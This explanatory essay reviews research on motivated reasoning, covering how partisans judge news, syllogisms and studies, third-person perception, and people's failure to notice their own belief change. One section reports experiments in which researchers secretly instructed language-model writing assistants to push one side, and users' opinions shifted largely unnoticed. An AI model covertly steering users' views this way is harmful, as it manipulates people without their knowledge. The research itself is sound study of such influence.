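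Pfänder and Altay reached a similar conclusion from 31 samples in which researchers had varied whether the news suited people's politics. This had no clear effect on how well people told true news from false. People leaned towards doubting opposing news by 0.58 standard deviations and towards believing congenial news by 0.20, though the lean towards belief could be chance. This suggests that readers scrutinize congenial claims less than opposing ones, but are not especially gullible about them.

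Sultan and colleagues say that familiarity could explain some or all of the apparent effect of agreement. People follow news that suits them, so congenial headlines may also be more familiar. In the six studies that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to believe a headline they recognised (an effect of 1.03). People might therefore accept a congenial headline because they have seen the claim before, rather than because they want it to be true.

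Careful thinking doesn't seem to remove this leniency. People who scored higher on a test of checking intuitive answers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but agreeing with a headline shifted their threshold for calling it true slightly more than it did for lower scorers. Sultan and colleagues urge caution about this result because the effect is small and other studies have failed to find it. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* tested whether 15 traits, including intellectual humility and open-minded thinking, were related to people's myside bias in judging political claims and claims about Covid-19 vaccines. No trait was reliably related to myside bias on both topics. Readers who consider themselves open-minded therefore can't assume that they judge both sides' claims by the same standard.

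The choice of headlines can determine which party looks more biased. Most researchers pick equal numbers of headlines that favour each side. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, instead drew 80 items at random from Google News and the archives of three fact-checking sites, and had 1,393 Americans each rate the accuracy of eight of them from 0 to 6. Agreement mattered more to liberals. By the model's estimates, the most liberal people rated items that suited their politics about 0.56 points higher than opposing ones, while the most conservative people showed no reliable difference. Conservatives were worse at telling true items from false ones, partly because more of the false items suited them. Both differences tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg rebalanced the items. Even in the original sample, truth affected most people's ratings more than agreement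 did, and people at the middle of the political scale rated true items 0.86 points higher than false ones.

### Who decides what counts as slanted

Fact-checkers can compare a headline with the evidence, but researchers who study slant have to rely on somebody's judgment of the text. They usually measure how far several judges agree with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. According to *News Ninja* (2024), crowd workers marking biased language reached 0.21 in one dataset, and experts reached 0.39 in another. Hinterreiter's three annotators reached 0.47, and the two most experienced reached 0.61. All three agreed on 119 slanted words and added another 97 after discussion, so 45% of the words participants had to match were ones on which one expert had at first disagreed.

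For *MBIC* (2021), ten crowd workers judged each of 1,700 news sentences. Workers agreed more with others of similar ideology, especially if they were liberal, and on 149 sentences they agreed too little to settle on a label. *In Plain Sight* (2019) describes careful annotators who sometimes marked a policy they disliked as negative bias. For example, a liberal annotator might mark a factual statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as biased against that politician.

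Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Asking for a better wording.** Crowd workers for *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (2018) had to accept each Wikipedia statement as fact and call it biased only if they could think of a more neutral way to put it. They called 37% of 4,952 statements biased. This keeps disagreement about the facts out of the judgment, but it can't catch omissions.
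- **Comparing outlets.** The annotators for *In Plain Sight* read three outlets' reports of the same event together, without knowing which outlet had written which. They could then see facts that one outlet had included and another had left out.
- **Using editors' corrections.** *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) takes the words that Wikipedia editors changed to make a sentence neutral as the right answers. Untrained workers in a 2013 study found the changed word in only 37% of cases, so even a sentence with a known problem is hard to diagnose.
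- **Choosing the judges.** An earlier project on Hindi news used two annotators with opposing political leanings, while *You Are What You Read* (2026) used only annotators with no party or ideological inclination. Researchers can hardly confirm such neutrality without relying on what people say about themselves, which the blind spot studies give reason to doubt.

None of these methods removes all judgment. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on Bangladeshi news, treats neutrality as "a negotiated discursive position rather than a natural default". This is plausible for a dispute like the one over rents, where even the word "cap" may sound more favorable to one side.

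Random disagreement among the experts mostly makes readers on both sides look worse at finding slant than they are. A shared political leaning among the experts is a more serious problem. If all three experts supported rent caps and overlooked the word "extortionate", it would not appear on their list. A supporter of the cap would lose no points for missing it, while a landlord who marked it would lose points for a false alarm. The study would then underestimate how much slant supporters of the cap miss in the tenants' article.

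Researchers can avoid much of this by keeping the words the same and changing only which side they favor. For example, half the readers might see "extortionate" applied to a landlord's rent and the other half to a tenants' group's legal fees. If supporters of the cap marked the word as slanted more often in the second version, and opponents more often in the first, that would be evidence of a double standard, and researchers wouldn't have to decide how slanted the word is.

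## Whether readers see bad arguments for conclusions they like

Researchers can write arguments with a known flaw and see who finds it, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a matter of logic. Experts disagree about which words are slanted, so the rent reader's claim that she notices bad arguments is easier to check than her claim that she notices slant.

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. Suppose a landlord argues:

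> Every policy that reduces new building hurts tenants. Rent caps reduce new building. Therefore, rent caps hurt tenants.

A tenant replies:

> Every policy that helps tenants reduces evictions. Rent caps reduce evictions. Therefore, rent caps help tenants.

The landlord's argument is valid. The reader may doubt a premise, but if she accepts both, she has to accept the conclusion. The tenant's argument is invalid, because a policy could reduce evictions without helping tenants, for instance by making landlords stop letting flats. It has the same form as "Every dog is an animal. Cats are animals. Therefore, cats are dogs."

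Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is. The reader would show this bias if she called the landlord's argument illogical and the tenant's logical.

### Political arguments with a right answer

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 924 visitors to a psychology website 16 political syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half were valid. Half had conclusions liberals tend to accept, such as "Abortion is not murder", and the other half had ones conservatives tend to accept, such as "Tax increases harm the economy". They were asked to assume the premises were true and say only whether the conclusion followed.

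Participants judged 73% of the syllogisms correctly. Both validity and politics strongly influenced their answers. With each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale, people were about 4 percentage points more likely to call a conservative argument valid and 4 points less likely to call a liberal one valid. Liberals and conservatives were therefore each better than the other group at finding flaws in the opposing side's arguments.

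In the next study, 1,489 volunteers had short training in logic, with feedback on four easy examples, before they evaluated four political arguments in everyday language. In one, a judge holds that people may kill any living thing that isn't a person. She considers a fetus a person, and concludes that nobody may kill a fetus. This doesn't follow, because her rule covers only things that aren't persons. Participants evaluated 53% of the arguments correctly, barely better than guessing, and politics still influenced their answers.

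The last study used a national sample of 552 liberals and 557 conservatives. They judged 56% of the political arguments correctly. The two groups did equally well on arguments with no political content. Their politics again affected their judgments of the political ones, but less than before.

Gampa and colleagues say that each side was better at finding flaws in the other side's arguments, but for conservatives this was true only in the first of the three studies. In the other two, they were no better than liberals at spotting bad liberal arguments, while liberals were still better at spotting bad conservative ones. The choice of arguments may explain the difference. In the national sample, conservatives agreed much more with the conservative conclusions than with the liberal ones, while liberals only slightly preferred the liberal conclusions. Gampa and colleagues call the effects modest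 and don't claim that either side is more biased.

### Paying people to be right

In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023) ran four similar studies, but linked the premises of each argument with a nonsense word so that nobody could have an opinion about them. One argument was that all dangers to tradition are "pavs" and all pavs are same-sex marriages, so all same-sex marriages are dangers to tradition. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises show at most that every danger to tradition is a same-sex marriage. Participants had stated their politics in a separate session days earlier, which made it harder to guess the purpose of the test.

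The largest of these studies had 439 American participants, who judged 24 arguments each. The table shows how often people at the ends and in the middle of the political scale judged the political arguments correctly:

| | Very liberal | Moderate | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid liberal arguments | 87% | 88% | 74% |
| Invalid liberal arguments | 40% | 43% | 59% |
| Valid conservative arguments | 74% | 81% | 91% |
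| Invalid conservative arguments | 52% | 47% | 40% |

Very liberal and very conservative participants both missed 60% of the bad arguments for their own side. They caught more of the other side's bad arguments but also rejected more of its good ones. Very conservative participants, for example, rejected 26% of the valid liberal arguments and 9% of the valid conservative ones. Overall, both groups judged 63–67% of arguments correctly, whichever side the arguments favoured.

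People were no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they liked the conclusion, but they were more willing to call those arguments valid. Their threshold for doing so was about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations lower. Studies of true and false headlines found the same pattern. A rough estimate of discernment (d′), which treats each group's averages as if they belonged to one person, was 0.87 for very liberal participants on liberal arguments and 0.69 on conservative ones. For very conservative participants, it was 1.09 on conservative arguments and 0.87 on liberal ones.

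Keller and colleagues offered a random half of these participants 10 cents per correct answer, which could nearly double their pay. Those offered the bonus got an average of 16.3 of the 24 arguments right, against 15.8 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus didn't weaken the influence of politics.

People probably believed their wrong answers rather than giving them to cheer for their side, because paying for correct answers made no difference. When researchers ask partisans about matters such as the state of the economy, payments do narrow the gap between parties, which suggests that some of that gap is cheering. Larger sums might have worked better here, although money doesn't help someone who can't see the flaw.

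The same thing happened in Germany among 85 students who supported environmentalism. They spotted 65% of the invalid arguments against environmentalist positions and 48% of those in favour, although they too earned money for right answers.

### From logic to evidence

Newspaper articles seldom contain syllogisms. The landlords' article is more likely to cite a study, and judging a study takes more than logic. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested whether people judge studies by their results. They chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against, and showed each student two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. The studies also used different methods, either comparing neighbouring states or following murder rates over time, and the researchers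 varied which method produced which result. Students also read criticisms of each study and replies to them.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people. In both versions, participants rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to 8:

| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
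| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Supporters and opponents each judged the study whose findings matched their view to be the better one. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it was about as strong in the replication as in the original 35 years earlier.

Lord, Ross and Lepper's conclusion that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart has not held up. They based it on students' reports that their views had hardened, and their experiment had no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they read. So a reader may call a study poor and still let it change her mind a little.

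To see what people do while they read, Taber and Lodge gave 262 students at Stony Brook University arguments about gun control and affirmative action (*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, 2006). They took the arguments from real organisations, such as the National Rifle Association, edited them to be similar in length and difficulty, and checked that students in general rated the two sides' arguments as equally strong. They told participants to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

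Participants still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. A computer secretly timed them, and they spent a second or two longer on opposing arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who knew more about politics or held stronger views spent 4 to 7 seconds longer, an increase of 25–50%. In the second of two experiments, participants also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote more thoughts about opposing arguments, and most of these were criticisms. When participants could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side.

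Taber and Lodge also reported that attitudes hardened. *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2025) found no hardening in two studies modelled on Taber and Lodge's, even on the issues each participant cared about most. But the uneven scrutiny doesn't depend on whether opinions harden.

### Rejecting one's own argument

In both of these experiments, the welcome and unwelcome texts were different texts. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge the same argument twice. They asked 237 Americans to solve five logic puzzles and write a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each puzzle again with another person's answer and reason, and could change their minds. On one puzzle, without telling the participants, the researchers showed them an answer they had not given as if it were their own, and presented their real answer and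 reason as someone else's.

About half of the participants later said they had noticed. Among those who had not, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same figures (58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones).

Participants were much less discerning about arguments they had written themselves. In the second experiment, they gave a quick answer to each puzzle, then had to justify it and could change it. On the puzzle that the researchers later tampered with, 17% of those with a wrong answer changed it, as did 13% of those with a right answer. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy about checking their own arguments but not about checking other people's.

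The results concern only the participants who missed the switch, and these people had done worse on the puzzle. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that they may not have been paying much attention. Another weakness is that participants who had answered wrongly then saw the right answer labelled as their own. They could have kept it because it looked right, without finding the flaw in the argument for the wrong one. The experiment is still good evidence that people treat an argument differently when they think it is somebody else's and disagree with its conclusion. The puzzles weren't political, so this effect doesn't require party loyalty.

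### Whether intelligence helps

More intelligent readers tend to judge arguments more accurately, but they seem to favour arguments for their own side about as much as other readers do. Keith Stanovich, one of the psychologists who found that more intelligent people have no smaller bias blind spot, has also found that myside bias is largely independent of cognitive ability. Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2020), in *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms*, gave participants a test of whether they check intuitive but wrong answers. According to Keller and colleagues, high scorers judged more syllogisms correctly, but the conclusions influenced them no less.

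Political knowledge might make the bias worse. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the most knowledgeable third of participants strongly favoured their own side's arguments, while the least knowledgeable third showed little or no bias. Each group had only about 20 people, but the pattern appeared for both issues. People who know more can think of more objections, and perhaps also have more reason to trust the views they already hold.

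In 2017, Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and three co-workers made a similar claim about skill with numbers. They asked Americans to work out from a small table whether a study showed that something worked. Such a table might show that crime fell in 225 of 300 cities that banned handguns in public and in 105 of 130 cities that did not. This counts against the ban, because crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 81% of those without one. But a reader who compares only 225 with 105 might think the ban works.

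When the table was about a treatment for skin rash, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the same numbers were about gun control, answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan calls his explanation motivated numeracy: skilled people do the division when their first impression threatens their side, but accept that impression when it suits them.

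Later studies support only part of this. When researchers repeated the experiment in North America and Western Europe, people still tended to read the table correctly more often when the right answer suited their politics, but this gap was no wider among people who were good with numbers. McKenna and Dunning (2024) ran three studies with 2,799 participants, using data about gun control. In the first two, people also got more answers right when the data favoured their politics, but McKenna and Dunning explain the bias differently from Kahan. Ballarini and Sloman had earlier failed to reproduce the effect in a study meant mainly to test a way of reducing bias. Guest writers on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned in *Key Insight* (2017) whether that study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

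The safest conclusion is that politics affects how people read numbers and that mathematical skill doesn't protect them. The evidence that skill makes the bias worse is weak.

### Can it be rational to be harder on the other side?

There is a good case that uneven scrutiny isn't a failure of reason, though many psychologists treat it as one. Most people would believe a friend who reported seeing a fox in the garden but would question her if she reported a tiger. Someone who is fairly sure of something has a reason to suspect evidence against it, even if she doesn't care whether it is true.

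Suppose the rent reader is 90% sure that rent caps reduce evictions. She knows that half of all studies on the subject are sound and report the truth, while the other half are flawed and are as likely to report one result as the other. If a study finds that caps don't reduce evictions, the chance that it is sound is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

If a study finds that caps do reduce evictions, the chance is:

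(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

She should therefore think the welcome study almost four times as likely to be sound as the unwelcome one, even if she has no wish to protect her opinion. The unwelcome study should also lower her confidence in rent caps from 90% to 75%. Guess and Coppock's participants behaved much like this, rating the unwelcome study as worse but still moving their opinions towards the evidence.

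Spending more time on the unwelcome study makes sense too, because it is more likely to contain a flaw. The philosopher Kevin Dorst has defended selective scrutiny along these lines. Benoît and Dubra (2016) go further in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, arguing that even the hardening of opinion that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

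People who want gun control usually also believe that it works. When they doubt a study that finds otherwise, the cause may be what they want or what they already believe, and an experiment that only sorts people by politics can't tell which. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have made this criticism of the standard designs. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) similarly examines how the numeracy effect is supposed to come about. Someone who thinks that gun bans work might check the arithmetic simply because the result surprised her.

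Taber and Lodge grant that one could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their paper, and that a carefully formed opinion may deserve more trust than an opponent's argument. But they point out that someone who turns every new piece of evidence into support for her view can no longer learn from any of it.

The reply works well for the death penalty ratings and for the extra seconds and objections in Taber and Lodge's experiments, but less well for the puzzles in the study by Trouche and colleagues. Participants had some reason to doubt an answer that differed from what they believed was their own, but many had ended up with wrong answers they could have corrected because they had not examined their own reasons critically enough.

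Having good reasons to believe a conclusion doesn't excuse mistakes about whether an argument for it is valid. Keller and colleagues note that it might be rational to doubt a single scientific article that contradicts one's experience, but the validity of a syllogism depends only on its form. The rent reader may have excellent grounds for thinking that rent caps help tenants, but those grounds don't make the tenant's argument valid.

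Judging an argument by its conclusion is sometimes reasonable. A student who calculates that a field is −12 metres long knows she has made a mistake before she finds it. Likewise, a person who is unsure of her logic might suspect an argument that leads from plausible premises to a conclusion she is sure is false. But participants were told to ignore what they knew about the subject, and the nonsense words left them with no premises to find plausible. A true conclusion is also weak evidence that an argument is good, since people often give poor reasons for things that are true. Judging the conclusion instead of inspecting the argument may save a reader time, but it won't show her the flaw in an argument whose conclusion she accepts.

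Even when it is reasonable to check one argument more closely than another, a reader has to remember the difference. If the rent reader finds three errors in the landlords' article after ten minutes of checking and none in the tenants' article after two minutes, she can't conclude that the tenants' article has fewer.

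## Whether readers know that a text has changed their minds

When the rent reader says that the landlords' article did not change her opinion, she is comparing what she thinks now with her memory of what she thought before reading it. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

### Third-person perception

Most people believe that media messages influence others more than themselves. Researchers call this third-person perception, a term that goes back to the sociologist W. Phillips Davison's article *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). Davison added that people sometimes act on the effect they expect a message to have on others. His evidence was thin. According to doc.surf's *Third person effect*, he ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each.

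Davison also drew on older polls. Monck's blog post *The Third Person Effect* quotes his account of two American surveys from 1945. Nearly four out of five respondents said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. Yet in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Davison ended by asking whether people overestimate the effects on others or underestimate the effects on themselves.

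Later research has confirmed the gap many times. In 2000, Paul, Salwen and Dupagne pooled 32 studies and found an average correlation of 0.50, which converts to a gap of about 1.15 standard deviations between the influence people see on others and on themselves. A larger meta-analysis by Sun, Pan and Shen in 2008 put the gap at about 0.65 standard deviations. In *The first-person effect*, Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) note that neither of the two meta-analyses they reconsidered had found a reversal, even for messages that people are proud to heed, such as public health advertisements.

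The usual method is to ask people how much a message influences them and how much it influences others, then subtract one answer from the other. Like the bias blind spot questionnaires, this compares one opinion with another. It can't answer Davison's question, because it doesn't measure how much the message actually influenced anyone.

### Felt change and measured change

In 1991, Albert Gunther tried to measure how well readers judge a text's effect, using an unflattering newspaper article about an American police chief. He compared the attitudes of people who had read the article with those of people who had not, then checked that difference against how much readers thought the article had changed them and others. Their estimates for themselves were more accurate than their estimates for others. An earlier study by Cohen and colleagues had found the opposite.

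Douglas and Sutton argue in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004) that such results are hard to interpret because the researchers measured attitudes with one question and perceived change with another. A reader who marks +2 when asked how much the article changed her opinion hasn't necessarily moved two points on the attitude scale.

In one study, 65 psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. A week later, they read an extract from a pro-gun website and rated the same statements four more times: for how they felt now, how they had felt before reading, and how they thought their classmates felt now and had felt before reading. The students' support for guns had risen from about 2.7 to 3.1, but they recalled starting at about 3.0.

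Two further studies used texts about fossil fuels and compared readers with a control group that had read nothing. Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, did the same with 96 British students and a page of conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana. The table shows the average changes on the seven-point scales:

| Text | Actual change | Change people saw in themselves | Change they saw in others |
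|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| In favour of fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Diana conspiracy theories | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

All four times, people judged more accurately how much others' minds had changed than how much their own had. Vanity can't fully explain this, because the text against fossil fuels argued for a view that most participants already held and presumably thought respectable, yet they noticed only about 60% of their movement towards it.

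The evidence is uneven, though. The amount by which people underestimate their own change is simply the error in their memory of the earlier opinion:

(now − before) − (now − recalled before) = recalled before − before

In the gun control and Diana studies, the recalled opinions clearly differed from the real ones. In the two fossil fuel studies, they differed by 0.33 and 0.22 points, which could be due to chance. Douglas and Sutton report stronger statistical significance for these differences, apparently because they treated the control group's average as exact, although it came from fewer than 50 people.

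The students' accuracy about their classmates may not be impressive either. They got the size of the change about right, but they thought their classmates had started out far more pro-gun than they had (3.75 against an actual 2.67). Anyone who assumed that a persuasive text moves a typical student by half a point would have been as accurate about the change.

Douglas and Sutton also asked the conventional questions about how much people think they and others are influenced. In two of their three studies, the gap between people's answers for themselves and for others was unrelated to the gap in the before-and-after ratings (correlations of −0.06 and 0.05), but in the other study the correlation was 0.40. Many of the answers used in the meta-analyses may therefore reflect people's general belief that they are hard to persuade more than an estimate of what a particular message did.

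### Remembering an opinion one no longer holds

In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell reported that students who had written an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, and then remembered having held that position beforehand. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman found the same effect after high school students discussed bussing pupils for racial integration. The members of each group began with the same opinion, except for one whom the researchers had recruited to argue the opposite. Most students shifted towards that member's view, and the opinion they remembered starting with was closer to their new one than to their original one.

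In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams tested whether readers notice when a text changes their beliefs. Early in the semester, American students rated from 1 to 9 how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited back only those with firm views. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a text of about 1,900 words on the research, either for or against spanking. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their original rating.

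In the table, 1 means completely convinced of the side the student originally took, 5 means unsure and 9 means completely convinced of the opposite side. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117.

| | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, congenial text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
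| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, congenial text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read a text opposing their view changed their answers by about 1.8 points, which took them most of the way to being unsure. Their memory of their original answers shifted three-quarters as far in the same direction, so they noticed about a quarter of the change.

Some of this is regression to the mean, because the researchers picked students with extreme answers. That probably also explains why students became slightly less convinced after reading a text that supported them. Subtracting the shifts in these congenial groups corrects for it, leaving a change of about 1.4 points that the opposing text caused and a memory error of about 0.9. About two-thirds of the change therefore still went unnoticed. Ordinary forgetting can't explain that, because all the students waited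 equally long and the researchers assigned the texts at random.

Students who understood the text better, as measured by how well they recognised its sentences or how much of its evidence they could list, remembered their earlier beliefs no more accurately. They also weren't simply copying the current rating they had just written down. Wolfe and Williams mention later work in which they asked about the earlier belief first, and the answers stayed the same.

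Michael Ross's 1989 theory offers an explanation. People seldom store their opinions with a date. When asked what they used to think, they start from their current opinion and adjust it according to whether they believe that sort of opinion changes. Most people assume that it doesn't, so they hardly adjust. Wolfe and Williams add that their students may have had little to remember. They chose spanking as the topic because few of the students had children or knew the research, and some may have made up their first answer on the spot. Someone who has campaigned for rent caps for years would surely remember that she supported them, though perhaps not how confident she was.

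People can also report changes that never happened. Participants in the 1979 death penalty experiment reported that their opinions had hardened, but Wolfe and Williams point out that this effect tends to disappear in similar studies when researchers compare ratings from before and after reading.

People can even adopt an opinion because they wrongly believe they already hold it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered some of people's answers to a political survey and showed them the altered answers as their own. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. Their attitudes shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among people who had also given reasons for the altered answers.

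### Repetition

Repetition can also make a claim more believable without any argument, which is known as the illusory truth effect. The most common explanation is that people process a familiar sentence more easily and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. The effect can last for months, and it occurs with political opinions as well as factual claims.

Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, showed 172 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. Some participants rated how interesting the headlines were, and others how truthful. Everyone then rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants who had rated interest judged repeated headlines more accurate than new ones (an effect of 0.33 standard deviations), but among those who had rated truthfulness the effect was only 0.10 and could have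 been chance. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but a second experiment, with about 400 people, gave the same pattern.

Knowledge only partly protects readers from believing false statements they have read. In a study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it, even if they could name the kilt when asked. Calvillo and Smelter describe experiments by Nadia Brashier and colleagues in which this effect disappeared when people judged whether a statement was true as they first read it, but only if they knew enough to recognise the false statements.

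Across all participants in the first experiment, repetition raised headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.09 points, a small effect next to the 0.50-point gap between true and false headlines. But repetition gives a reader nothing to notice. If the rent reader has seen in a dozen newsletters that rent caps reduce evictions, the claim feels like something she knows.

### Suggestions that arrive while one is writing

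Some of the clearest recent evidence on unnoticed influence comes from people who were writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others used a tool that suggested text as they wrote, as many email and document programs now do. The suggestions came from GPT-3, a language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the tool offered a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word.

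*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose the topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people on more contentious questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. If a participant began writing with "In my view", the AI assistant might add that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

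Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that writers' attitudes ended up almost half a point closer to the AI assistant's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the writers called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most were unaware of the bias and its influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Warnings are less effective than training that lets people discover that they have just been fooled.

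The same arguments had a smaller effect when people only read them as static text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to build its arguments into their own writing, which fits the finding by Strandberg and colleagues that giving reasons for an opinion strengthens it. But according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted no suggestions, so the assistant must also work in some other way. These writers were presumably the most inclined to disagree with the assistant, which makes their shift more striking.

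*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such an assistant, suggests why the influence is hard to feel. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they used their own judgment at each step, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they were judging. The study was not designed to establish causes. Still, the rent reader is in a similar position when she accepts each fact in the tenants' article, because she can't weigh the facts its writer left out.

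The half-point shift is an average, so it doesn't by itself show that most writers were influenced without noticing. If a quarter of them had moved by two points and the others not at all, the average would be the same, and the three-quarters who felt no influence would have been right. The spanking experiments don't have this weakness, because Wolfe and Williams had each student's earlier answer and found that the students who changed more also misremembered more.

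### The case that people are hard to move

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who also worked on the experiment in which people rejected their own arguments, thinks people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he reasons that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. People must therefore have evolved ways to evaluate messages, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already think, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When a message fails these checks, they keep the opinion they had.

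Mercier argues that this is why most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Even Nazi propaganda mainly worked on people who already sympathized with it. Maja Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic radio broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews in areas with a history of antisemitism and reduced denunciations in areas where antisemitism had been weak.

The best measurements of persuasion come from election campaigns. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American politics. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported 59 randomised experiments on political advertisements, with about 34,000 participants. On average, an advertisement changed viewers' opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their voting intentions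 by 0.7 percentage points.

Strandberg and colleagues cite a study that followed people for almost four decades and found that their party affiliation had stayed the same, while a minority of their other attitudes fluctuated in small steps. If single messages often changed people's views a lot, their politics would shift more than this. *Resistance to Persuasion* (2022), a review in a psychology encyclopedia, attributes resistance to motives that can also make persuasion work, including the wish to be right and to stay consistent with oneself.

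A voter who says that a campaign advertisement won't change her vote is therefore almost certainly correct, whatever she thinks of her ability to resist persuasion. Confidence in that ability might also benefit her, because people who are confident that they can defend their opinions are more willing to read opposing material and more likely to change their minds when they do. Wolfe and Williams worry that people who regard their beliefs as fixed will instead see no point in reading the other side.

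### Where the evidence conflicts

The sizes of the effects conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different situations. The shift was 0.05 points in an advertising experiment and half a point in one with a writing assistant, both on five-point scales. Wolfe and Williams and Jakesch and colleagues chose topics on which people did not hold firm views, whereas American voters know which party they support. Participants in an experiment also read the whole text and answer questions straight away, usually without hearing the other side. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people when they reached them long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that the effect then faded. Few of the experiments on unnoticed change followed people for even a week.

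Mercier expects people to change their minds when they meet good arguments, so being persuaded by a text isn't in itself gullible. Students who knew nothing of the research on spanking had good reason to become less sure after reading 1,900 words about it. Their mistake was misremembering what they had thought before. Open vigilance doesn't prevent this, since a person can weigh an argument carefully, accept it, and a few minutes later believe that she always thought so.

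The small effects in politics also change the answer to Davison's question. Suppose someone assumes that any persuasive message moves other people by half a point and barely moves her. She would be right about how much the pro-gun text moves others but would underestimate its effect on herself, as Douglas and Sutton found. With a campaign advertisement that moves people by 0.05 points, she would be right about herself but would overestimate the effect on others. People seem to make much the same assumption about every message, so whether they misjudge themselves or others depends on how persuasive the message is.

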